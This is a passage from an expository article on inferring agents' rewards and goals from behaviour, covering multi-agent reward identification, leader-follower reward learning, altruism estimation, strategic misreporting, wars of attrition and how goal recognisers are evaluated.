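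The same rewards can also produce different behaviour. In game 1, it is also an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt hare, because one who switched to stag alone would get 0 instead of 1. An observer who sees everyone in a village hunting hare may conclude that they don't much like stag, when they would all be better off hunting it together. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the inferred rewards to fit every equilibrium of the true game, not only the one observed. That would narrow the possibilities, but the observer would have to know all the equilibria, and finding even one can take an impractical amount of computing.

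### What noisy choice repairs

As with a single actor, the observer learns more if the hunters make mistakes. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each agent follows the noisily rational rule and correctly predicts how often the others make each choice. Because each agent sometimes chooses each of its options, the observer gets some evidence about all of them.

Take game 1, with β = 0.5 for the first hunter and β = 1 for the second. In equilibrium, the first hunts stag about 78.4 per cent of the time and the second about 89.4 per cent. Suppose the observer knows both values of β and knows that the hunters have the same payoffs. Let *x* be the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and *y* the advantage of hare over stag when the other hunts hare. The exponential rule ties each hunter's average advantage from stag to the odds that the hunter chooses it:

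$$0.894x - 0.106y = \frac{1}{0.5}\ln\frac{0.784}{0.216} \approx 2.58$$

$$0.784x - 0.216y = \ln\frac{0.894}{0.106} \approx 2.13$$

Apart from rounding, the solution is *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, as in game 1. This rules out game 2, where *y* is −1, and game 3, where *x* is 0. (The observer is lucky that the hunters differ in β. If both had the same β, they would hunt stag equally often, and the two equations would be identical.)

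Even so, the observer has recovered only two differences between payoffs, not the four payoffs themselves. Adding 100 to both of a hunter's payoffs for the case where the other hunts stag would not change that hunter's behaviour, because the extra 100 comes whichever animal the hunter chooses. But it would make the hunter willing to give up a great deal to keep the other hunting stag. To predict a bargain between the two, or how much one would give up to influence the other, the observer still needs to know how much each hunter gains when the other hunts stag.

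The difficulty grows with the number of options, because each agent has a payoff for every combination of its own action and the other's, but its behaviour depends only on averages of these payoffs over the other's actions. Freihaut and Ramponi show that one way to address this is to assume that each payoff is the sum of a part that depends on one agent's action and a part that depends on the other's. If the game is also strictly competitive, the observer can recover the rewards for each agent's own actions up to a constant.

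Freihaut and Ramponi also say that noise leaves only one equilibrium, which is true if there is enough noise. With β = 5 for both hunters in game 1, they nearly always hunt stag in one equilibrium and hunt it less than 1 per cent of the time in another. The equations hold in both, so the observer can still use them to estimate rewards. But the rewards alone then don't predict which animal the hunters will go after in the next village.

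### When the rewards in a competitive game are identifiable

In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so both players' behaviour is evidence about a single set of payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, work out when that evidence is enough to identify the payoffs, assuming noisily rational players with a known β. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, their behaviour supplies *m* + *n* − 2 equations like those for the hunters. The observer also needs a formula that expresses every payoff in terms of *d* unknown quantities. These quantities are identifiable exactly when *d* of the equations are independent, so *d* can be at most *m* + *n* − 2.

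Suppose a thief chooses between the two depots and a guard chooses which one to protect. The thief gets the depot's value if it is unguarded and nothing otherwise. There are two unknowns, *V_A* and *V_B*, and 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 equations. If the thief goes to A with probability *t* and the guard protects A with probability *g*, then with β = 1 the equations are

$$(1-g)V_A - gV_B = \ln\frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad tV_A - (1-t)V_B = \ln\frac{g}{1-g}$$

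If A is worth 4 and B is worth 1, the guard protects A 81 per cent of the time and the thief goes there 49 per cent of the time. An observer who counted only the thief's visits would think the thief slightly preferred B. If the observer also counted how often the guard protected A, they could solve the equations and recover the values of 4 and 1.

Two equations are not always enough to determine the two values. If the depots are equally valuable, both players choose each one half the time, and both equations reduce to *V_A* = *V_B*. The observer learns that the depots are worth the same, but not whether each is worth 1 or 1,000. If the guard sometimes fails to stop the thief and the observer doesn't know how often, the failure rate is a third unknown, and there are still only two equations.

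In such cases, Liao and colleagues' method estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit the behaviour. The estimated set approaches the true one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. More data doesn't narrow the set to a single answer, because different payoffs can explain the same behaviour.

All this depends on knowing that the game is zero-sum. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) point out in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that, on Freihaut and Ramponi's analysis, behaviour may not even reveal whether agents are cooperating or competing.

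### Learning rewards by varying one's own behaviour

An observer who takes part in the game can also gather evidence by changing what the other agent responds to. Bergerault and colleagues study this with a *leader*, who commits to a policy (possibly a random mixture of actions), and a *follower*, who sees the policy and responds by the noisily rational rule. The leader wants to know the follower's rewards so that it can choose the policy that leads the follower to respond in the way that is best for the leader.

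They first prove that a leader who only watches the follower respond to one fixed policy may never learn which type of follower it faces. To illustrate their construction, suppose a ranger patrols by day on a share *q* of days and by night on the rest, and a poacher chooses between the river and the forest. The ranger wants the poacher at the river, where there is little to poach. The river's advantage over the forest is *q* − 0.5 for one type of poacher and 0.5 − *q* for the other. If the ranger always keeps *q* at 0.5, neither place has an advantage and both types go to the river half the time, so the ranger can't distinguish them however long the records run.

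With β = 2, the ranger's best policy against the first type is to patrol only by day, which sends the poacher to the river 73 per cent of the time. Against the second type, the best policy is to patrol only by night, and patrolling only by day sends the poacher to the river just 27 per cent of the time. Any policy the ranger chooses without knowing the type will fall at least 23 percentage points short of the best possible result against one of them.

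Ten days of patrolling only in daylight would probably be enough to tell the two types apart. Each visit to the river multiplies the odds for the first type by *e*, or about 2.7, and each visit to the forest divides them by the same amount. Seven visits to the river and three to the forest would give odds of 55 to 1. This resembles changing a toll to find a switching point, except that the ranger varies its own behaviour instead of a price.

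Few cases are this simple, so Bergerault and colleagues give a general method for choosing which policies to try. The leader knows β and the list of things the follower might care about, but not their weights. In each round:

1. The leader commits to a policy and sees one response.
2. It finds the weights that make all the responses so far most probable.
3. For every policy it could try next, it works out how much the response would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights.
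4. It tries the most informative policy.

At the end, the leader adopts the policy that would be best if its estimated weights were right. Its *loss* is how much worse it then does than a leader who knew the true weights. After a warm-up phase, the loss is very likely to be below a limit that falls roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where *K* is the number of further interactions. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as many interactions. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games, apart from slowly changing factors that they leave out of the formula. The warm-up that the proof requires can be very long, since its length grows exponentially with β and the size of the weights, but in their main experiment it made little difference.

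A small game in their tests shows why the leader has to choose its experiments deliberately. Only one of the leader's actions affects what the follower can gain, so only that action reveals anything about the follower's rewards. A leader who assumes that the follower is indifferent expects 0.5 from that action and a sure 0.75 from any other, so it would never try the action that could correct its assumption, even though that action brings 0.88. Leaders using the new method learned this quickly, while leaders who picked policies at random took longer, and the gap widened as the number of uninformative actions increased.

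The main experiment simulates Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark based on recorded elephant movements. The park has 23 accessible locations, and rangers choose a mixture of 23 patrol schedules. The poacher sees the mixture and picks a location. A location that patrols cover completely keeps a third of its value to the poacher, and the rangers have to learn how coverage affects value from where the poacher goes.

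Bergerault and colleagues compared their method with random choices of policy and with three methods that learn from experts who have already solved the game. One of these three, derived from Liao and colleagues' work, also used the rangers' actions, which gave it twice as many observations. Over 50 runs, varying the policy roughly matched or beat all the alternatives. The difference from the best expert-based method was small when the rangers kept their original objective. It was clearer when they received ten new objectives, such as protecting particular areas, and had to plan for them without watching the poacher again. That fits the theory, since a new objective calls for new patrols, and the poacher's responses to the old patrols may help little in predicting responses to the new ones.

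The simulated poacher followed exactly the rule that the method assumes, and the leader saw every choice it made. Real poachers try not to be seen. The method also needs accurate estimates only of the rewards that affect which policy the leader should choose, so the leader can achieve a low loss without measuring everything the follower values.

### Concern for others as a confound

When agents affect one another, an action can serve the actor's own goal or someone else's. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two in a formula for groups of *n* agents:

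$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here *r_i* is what agent *i* gains for itself, and λ*_i* is its *altruism*, the weight it gives to the average gain of the others. As with ρ in the model of helping and hindering, a negative λ*_i* means the agent wants the others to do badly.

Suppose a cook will accept up to 3 units of effort to deliver a soup. The soup may be worth 3 to the cook, or it may be worth 1 to the cook and 4 to a colleague, with the cook having an altruism of 0.5, which gives 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If the effort the cook accepts is the only evidence, watching more shifts with that colleague won't show which explanation is right. With a colleague who doesn't care about soup, the cook would still accept up to 3 units of effort under the first explanation, but only 1 under the second.

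Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that varying an agent's partners in this way can be enough in general. If each agent appears in two groups that behave differently enough, an observer with unlimited data can identify each agent's altruism exactly and its own rewards up to a constant. Adding one extra agent is enough to form the groups. The proof assumes that the agents play a noisy equilibrium, know one another's rewards, and are each equally altruistic towards everyone. People often aren't equally altruistic towards everyone. If the cook likes the first colleague and not the second, changing partners also changes the cook's altruism, so the comparison no longer isolates how much the cook values the soup.

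They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two on each shift. One chef gained from cooking, another from delivering and the third from both, and all three were selfish or slightly spiteful. Each method used observations of the chefs to produce an AI partner for one of them, with the partner's altruism set anywhere from strongly hostile to strongly kind. The table compares the errors in what the methods inferred and in how well the chef did with the partner, relative to a partner based on the true rewards. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 1.

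| Method | Pairs watched | Error in altruism | Error in own rewards | Error in chef's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | All three | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | One | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method | One | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

All the methods received the same amount of data, so the difference between the first two rows comes from observing the chefs with different partners. With MAMQL, making the AI partner kinder did not help the chef and sometimes did harm, probably because the AI was working hard to give the chef something the chef didn't want. For example, if a chef blocks the cooking pot out of spite and the observer concludes that the chef likes blocked pots, a kinder assistant will block more of them.

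One pair or group is sometimes enough, though. Another of Villin and Dimitrakakis's methods assumes that the agents play a noisy equilibrium. In random three-player games, its error in estimating altruism was 0.059 with data from one group and 0.040 with data from several. It was less reliable with four players.

### When it pays to misstate a value

An actor who knows that its behaviour will affect later prices has a reason to act as if it values the goal more or less than it does. This deception differs from hiding *which* goal it is pursuing, since the observer may know the goal.

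In the assurance game, Column gives up 0.5 by switching to problem D and Row gains 1, so any payment from Row between 0.5 and 1 leaves both better off. Column would like 0.9 and may say it won't accept less. If Row makes one final offer of 0.6, Column loses 0.1 by refusing it, so a refusal would be good evidence that Column gives up more than 0.6 by switching. But if Column expects a better offer tomorrow, a refusal today is much weaker evidence of this.

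The same thing can happen at the toll gate. The robot's true switching point is a toll of 6, so at a toll of 4 it gains 2 more by going to A than to B. If it goes to B anyway, and the observer responds by lowering the toll to 2 for the next ten trips, the robot loses 2 now and saves 20 later. The observer then records a switching point below 4, which is too low. Bergerault and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because it assumes that the follower responds to each policy without trying to influence what the leader learns.

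One remedy is to stop the actor's answer from affecting the price. The observer asks the robot for the highest toll it would pay, then draws a toll at random. If the draw is below the robot's answer, the robot goes to A and pays the toll drawn. Otherwise it goes to B. If the most the robot would really pay is 6, its best strategy is to answer 6. If it said 4, a draw of 5 would send it to B when A was still the better trip, and if it said 8, a draw of 7 would send it to A at a higher toll than the trip was worth. This works only if the robot believes that the observer won't use the answer to set tolls later.

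When nobody can arrange such a procedure, an actor can make a high value believable by doing something that would not be worthwhile if the value were low. Any robot can say "I really need that charger", however little it values the charger. Suppose a robot can secure the charger by waiting outside, and that waiting reduces its payoff by 3. A robot that values the charger at 10 would gain 7 by waiting, and one that values it at 2 would lose 1, so only the first will wait. Waiting is then a *costly signal*. If waiting reduced the payoff by only 1, both robots would wait, and an observer could not tell them apart. Even when the signal works, it shows only that the robot values the charger at 3 or more.

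### Waiting for a rival to give up

Signals are harder to read when two rivals send them at once, because how long each is willing to continue depends on how soon it expects the other to stop. In the standard model, the *war of attrition*, two rivals want one prize. Each knows what the prize is worth to itself, but knows only that its value to the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both lose 1 per unit of time until one quits and the other gets the prize.

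Let *T*(*v*) be the time at which a rival with value *v* quits, and suppose that higher values mean later times. If both rivals are still there at time *T*(*v*), each knows that the other's value lies between *v* and 1. Staying until *T*(*v* + d*v*) costs *T′*(*v*) d*v*. It wins the prize if the other's value lies in the small gap between *v* and *v* + d*v*, which has a probability of d*v*/(1 − *v*). A rival with value *v* should quit when the cost and the expected gain are equal:

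$$T'(v) = \frac{v}{1-v}$$

A rival who values the prize at nothing quits at once, so *T*(0) = 0, and integrating gives

$$T(v) = -v - \ln(1-v)$$

For a value of 0.5, this is −0.5 + 0.693, or about 0.19. A rival still present at 0.19 therefore has a value above about 0.5, but that value could be 0.51 or 0.99.

| Still present at time | Value is above | Average value of rivals who stay this long |
|---|---|---|
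| 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 1.40 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Someone who pays 0.19 for a guaranteed prize shows only that it is worth at least 0.19 to them. Paying the same amount in the war of attrition implies a higher value, because the payment bought only a chance of winning. Staying until 1.40, as in the last row, can be rational even though the rival has then paid more than the prize could be worth to anyone. That money is gone whether the rival stays or leaves, so the choice at each moment depends only on whether waiting a little longer is worthwhile.

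When one rival quits, an observer learns much more about the loser than about the winner. The quitting time reveals the loser's value exactly, since each value has its own quitting time, but it shows only that the winner's value is higher. To produce this information, each rival loses 1/6 on average by holding out, so together they lose 1/3 over a prize that is worth an average of 2/3 to the winner.

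To infer a rival's value from how long it waits, the observer has to know what the rivals believe and what waiting costs them. If both values could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and both rivals knew this, a rival that stayed until 0.19 would have a value above about 0.75. If the range were 0 to 1 but waiting cost each of them half as much, that rival's value would be above about 0.38. The observer also has to know that the rivals make no errors, because otherwise a rival might have left early by mistake or stayed late out of stubbornness.

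### What animals assess in a fight

Biologists use models like this one to study animals that fight over food, territory or mates. An animal's willingness to continue depends on both its fighting ability and how much it values the prize. Rivals can also value the same prize differently. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* gives the example of a hungry animal, which may fight longer for food than one that has just eaten. A territory may also be worth more to its owner, who has spent time learning its layout, than to an intruder. *Subjective and objective components of resource value additively increase aggression* distinguishes the qualities of the resource, such as the size of a food item, from the animal's circumstances. In contests between parasitoid wasps, both increased aggression, and their effects were additive.

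In theory, an animal should do better if it can also judge what the prize is worth to its rival. *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* explains that natural selection should favour contestants that gather this kind of information, but adds that major gaps remain in what biologists know about how animals do so.

Biologists cite Arnott and Elwood's 2008 review of the evidence on resource value for the finding that contestants often assess what a resource is worth and adjust how they fight. That finding concerns an animal's own valuation and doesn't establish that the animal estimates its rival's. A longer fight against a hungry rival doesn't establish this either, because the hungry rival is slower to give up, which would prolong the fight anyway.

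The war of attrition shows how an animal could manage without that estimate. Each animal's quitting time depends on the value it places on the prize and on what rivals are like in general, not on an assessment of its particular opponent. *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment* describes a similar strategy for fighting ability, called *self-assessment*, in which an animal continues until it reaches its own limit. In *mutual assessment*, it also gathers information about the opponent. Siamese fighting fish do this, according to Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* (2019), by Arnott and Elwood, but not all animals do. An animal that can judge an opponent's size or strength may still be unable to tell how hungry the opponent is.

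A better test would change only how much the rival values the contested resource, for example by feeding some rivals and not others, and then check whether the other animal gives up after a different amount of effort or injury. If the amount is always the same, the animal is probably responding to its own limit. If it gives up sooner against hungry rivals, it may be judging their motivation, though the experimenter would still have to rule out that hungry rivals hit harder.

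## Checking a recogniser and a value estimate

Testing a goal recogniser is easier than checking what an animal believed about its rival, because the tester usually knows the actor's true goal and can compare it with the recogniser's answer. But testers can make this comparison in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same program.

### Ties, rejected goals and early answers

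The usual measure is accuracy, the share of problems in which the true goal is among those the recogniser ranks first. A recogniser that ranks all candidates equal is therefore always accurate, so researchers also report the *spread*, the average number of goals tied for first place. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* combines the two into a precision score, in which a correct answer counts as 1 divided by the number of goals tied for first. This is how often an assistant would be right if it picked one of the tied goals at random. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) points out that an assistant would have to pick this way. GPT-OSS-20B's early lead over landmark counting disappears on this measure. With a tenth of the actions visible, its precision was 28 per cent, and landmark counting's was 39 per cent.

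"Accuracy" also has a second meaning. Pereira and colleagues describe it in words as above, but their formula scores a yes-or-no verdict on every candidate goal, so a program also gets credit for each wrong goal it rejects. On one map in *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023), a method that named one goal at a time was right 51.5 per cent of the time but had a reported accuracy of 87.9 per cent. Those figures are consistent with a list of eight candidates, where each wrong answer produces two wrong verdicts out of eight, one on the goal named and one on the goal missed. Guessing at random among eight goals would score 78 per cent by that formula.

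A correct answer may also come too late to use. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) measures how often the true goal ranks first after each observation, and how many observations before the end the recogniser settles on it for good. Suppose that, out of ten observations, the true goal ranks first after the second, the third, and every one from the seventh onwards. It ranks first six times out of ten, but the recogniser settles on it only for the last four.

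In the benchmark used in the landmark and language-model tests, "10 per cent of actions seen" means a random tenth of the whole plan, which may include the last action. Those scores therefore measure how well a recogniser identifies the goal when actions are missing, not how early it does so. The library from Shamir and colleagues tests recognisers both on scattered actions and on the opening part of each run.

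### Accurate but overconfident

A recogniser is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that a goal it rates at 80 per cent is the true goal 80 per cent of the time. The table below shows 100 made-up predictions from a recogniser that chooses between two depots.

| Stated probability of its top goal | Predictions | Correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70 | 63 | 90% |
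| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

This recogniser is right 85 times out of 100, which is good. But its 70 most confident predictions should include less than one error, and they include seven. If acting on a correct prediction gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 20, then acting gains 0.79 on average when predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, but loses 1.1 on average when they are right 90 per cent of the time.

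A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the stated and observed columns, weighted by the number of predictions in each row. *Generative Bayesian Filtering for State Estimation* (2026) gives the formula, which here comes to

$$0.7 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 8.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

Much smaller errors are possible. *ICMAPE* (2026), which presents a method for exploration by several agents, reports an average error of 0.65 points over 10,000 runs, with a gap of at most 2 points in any of ten bands. The average was low partly because more than half of the predictions were below 10 per cent, where the gap was close to zero.

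Calibration isn't enough. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a program that always states the average rate can have a calibration error of zero. If robots go to each of the two depots equally often, a program that always answers "50 per cent" is perfectly calibrated but useless. The *Brier score* penalises such uninformative answers. For each prediction, it adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth (1 for the true goal and 0 for the others), and lower is better. The 50 per cent program scores 0.50 and the recogniser in the table scores 0.25. Correcting the recogniser's probabilities to the observed frequencies would improve its score only to 0.24, so overconfidence that barely affects the Brier score can still matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to act.

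Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities can rank programs differently. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, compared recognisers on recordings of pedestrians at intersections. A neural network trained to name the goal was right 57 per cent of the time, and a method that tracks many simulated walkers was right 54 per cent of the time. Yet the network had the worse Brier score, 0.39 against 0.36. Both gaps are within the margin of error, but the reversal fits Anschel and Keren's explanation that such networks learn to put all the probability on one goal, even when the evidence supports several. (They also report how often each program was very confident of a wrong goal. Some of those rates exceed the same program's total error rate, so they can't be shares of all its predictions.)

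Overconfidence is often easy to reduce. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a study of predicting drivers' manoeuvres, describes methods that use held-out data to adjust a model's output without changing the model. For the recogniser in the table, this would mean reading "99 per cent" as 90 per cent. The correction works only as long as new actors behave like those in the held-out data.

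### When one planner generates all the tests

Researchers usually generate test behaviour with a planning program, and such programs tend to favour some plans over equally good ones. If two routes to a canteen are equally short, a planner may return the same one every time. A recogniser that learns from those walks, or that plans with the same program, can do well in the test and then fail with a person who takes the other route. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, published in February 2026, argues that all existing datasets have this bias because they come from planners that search in much the same way.

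Using one planner for the actor and another for the recogniser reduces the problem. Vered and Kaminka did this in 2017, giving the actor's planner five minutes per route and the recogniser's one second. Thomas and colleagues' test runs appear to come from the same trained network that scores them, so perfect final accuracy is less impressive.

The 2026 remedy is to generate many different plans for each goal. The researchers used a planner that returns the several best plans instead of one, took five plans per goal, and hid some of the actions in each. They then counted how many of the five versions a recogniser got right. In their opening example, with half the actions hidden, landmark counting found the right stack of blocks in only one of the five versions. The table shows the average share of named goals that were right, for each number of versions the recogniser had to solve for a goal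 to count.

| Share of actions seen | At least one of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

When few actions are visible, success on one plan is clearly a poor guide to success on the next, but it's less clear that planner bias is the reason. Some of the fall would happen by chance. A recogniser with an independent 50 per cent chance of solving each of five versions would solve at least one 97 per cent of the time, but all five only 3 per cent of the time. The versions also differ in which actions were hidden as well as in the plan, and the five plans were almost equally easy when nothing was hidden.

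The comparison with the old dataset doesn't show how much the old scores were inflated either. With a tenth of the actions visible, landmark counting was 85 per cent accurate on the old dataset. On the new one, it is 89 per cent accurate if it has to solve only one of the five versions and 76 per cent accurate if it must solve all five, so the old figure lies within the new range. The study also tested only one recogniser, and all five plans came from a single planner. Testing with many plans per goal is still better than testing with one.

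Datasets can introduce bias, as planners can. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) found that in a widely used dataset, nearly all the candidate goals within a problem contain the same number of facts. Testing on that dataset would not expose a recogniser that wrongly favours short goals over long ones.

### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

A recogniser can pass all these tests and still depend on assumptions that will fail in use. A tester can break them one at a time:

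| What the tester changes | Example in the corridor | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Some observations are missing | The observer sees only the second and sixth steps | The probabilities become less extreme |
| Some observations are false | A sensor records a step left as a step right | The true goal regains the lead after a few more steps |
| The actor's model of the world is different | The robot wrongly believes that B is closed | The observer doesn't treat a walk to A as proof that A is worth more |
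| The true goal is not on the list | The robot is cleaning the floor | No listed goal gets a high probability |
| Actors share a resource | Another robot takes B's only charger, and the first turns round | The observer considers the lost charger before concluding that the robot always wanted A |

Missing and false observations are the easiest to produce, and several datasets include them. Tests in which the observer and the actor have different models of the world are rarer. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) made the observer's model between 20 and 80 per cent incomplete. An actor with false beliefs needs a separate test, in which the tester gives the actor's planner a wrong map and leaves the observer's map correct.

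Anschel and Keren ran the test with an unlisted goal. They removed the true goal from the list in 200 simulated runs, leaving three wrong ones, and recorded how often each program gave one of them a final probability of at least 90 per cent. A recogniser that runs a separate tracking filter for each goal did so in every run, a simple rule based on distance and heading in 95 per cent, the method that tracks many simulated walkers in 38 per cent, and their own program, WoRD, in 3 per cent. The 90 per cent threshold exaggerates WoRD's advantage over the simulated walkers. On average, WoRD still gave its top candidate a probability of 80 per cent when all the candidates were wrong, compared with 82 per cent for the simulated walkers.

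Shared resources have had less attention, and Thomas and colleagues' tests left them out.

### Testing a value estimate by changing the costs

None of these tests shows whether an observer has correctly estimated how much an agent values a goal. An observer whose estimates are wrong can still predict every choice correctly, as happened when the observer overestimated the simulated Shanghai driver's concern for fuel.

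Comparing an estimate with how often the actor chooses each goal doesn't solve this. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) compares each goal's estimated probability with the probability that generated the behaviour, and reports the largest gap. If the robot goes to B 98 per cent of the time and the estimate is 95 per cent, the gap is three percentage points. This is a sensible check on a prior, but even a gap of zero wouldn't show that the observer has the values right.

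Predicting trips held back at random is no better a test, because their costs are the same as those of the other trips. Robots with very different values can all go to A on 95 per cent of trips when there is no toll, so an observer who mistook one for another would predict the held-back trips just as well.

So before watching, the observer should state a prediction for a cost or an alternative that was not used in the estimate. This applies even to an estimate from a switching point. Suppose the robot gives up on A at a toll of 6, and an observer who assumes that every step costs 1 concludes that A is worth 10 more than B. To check this, the tester starts the robot two steps further left, so that both depots are five steps away. If the observer is right, the robot should now give up on A at a toll of 10.

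Suppose the robot gives up at a toll of 8.5 instead. The observer has then misjudged something, perhaps by missing a downward slope to the left. If each step left costs the robot only 0.25, the original switching point implies a difference in value of 4.75, not 10, and the new switching point should be 4.75 + 5 − 1.25 = 8.5. The first experiment could not have revealed the mistake, because both explanations fit a switch at a toll of 6.

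Passing such a test supports the estimate only for changes of that kind. Moving the starting point tests the estimate of how much A minds walking, but not how much of the value A places on the goal comes from a later job, such as the roof inspection. The most useful change is the one for which the remaining explanations' predictions differ most.

### Showing which observations mattered

When a prediction fails, or a person has to decide whether to rely on one, it helps to know which observations produced it. The *weight of evidence* of an observation *o* for goal *G*₁ over goal *G*₂ is

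$$\log \frac{P(o \mid G_1)}{P(o \mid G_2)}$$

where both probabilities take the earlier observations as given. Adding the weights to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the logarithm of the final odds. In the corridor with β = 1, each step left has a weight of 2 for A over B, and each step right has a weight of −2. Three steps left therefore add up to 6, which is the familiar 403 to 1.

Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, use such weights to explain why the recogniser favours one goal and why it doesn't favour another. The second explanation also includes what the actor would have done if it had been pursuing that other goal. In their grid example, the actor moved right, but would have moved up if its goal had been goal 1.

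Their program, however, scores each observation by the odds after everything seen so far, which is a running total, rather than by the observation's own weight. In the grid example, the totals for goal 2 over goal 1 are 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85, so the program picks the last move as the main reason for goal 2. The moves' own weights are the steps between those totals, 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16, so the first move did most to separate the goals. Whenever evidence builds up steadily, the program will pick the latest observation.

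The user studies had mixed results. In the first, three people marked the most important moves in 15 scenes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The program fully agreed with them on why a goal was likely in 11 scenes, and on why another goal was not in 14. In the second, with 65 people, those who saw explanations predicted the player's goal better than those who saw only the recogniser's output. They also rated the recogniser more reliable and safer, but not clearly more predictable.

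The third study is the most informative, because it included people who worked without a recogniser. In it, 280 people judged where ships were heading and whether to send the coast guard. People who saw the recogniser's output without explanations judged destinations worse than people who had no recogniser. Adding explanations of both the evidence and what the ship would otherwise have done removed this disadvantage, but the advantage over having no recogniser was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Explanations that gave only the evidence made people more likely to follow the recogniser when it was wrong, and adding what the ship would otherwise have done reduced this effect. No version made a detectable difference to the coast guard decision, and people with explanations took longer.

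Alshehri and colleagues also found that the full explanations increased trust on all four of their measures. More trust is good only if the recogniser is reliable. An explanation can't establish that, because its weights come from the same model as the prediction, so if β is too high, every weight is too large.

The same calculation can show which observations a value estimate depends on. If β = 1 and we want to know whether A is worth 100 more than B or only 10 more, a single trip to A with a toll of 50 gives more evidence than 17,000 trips without a toll.
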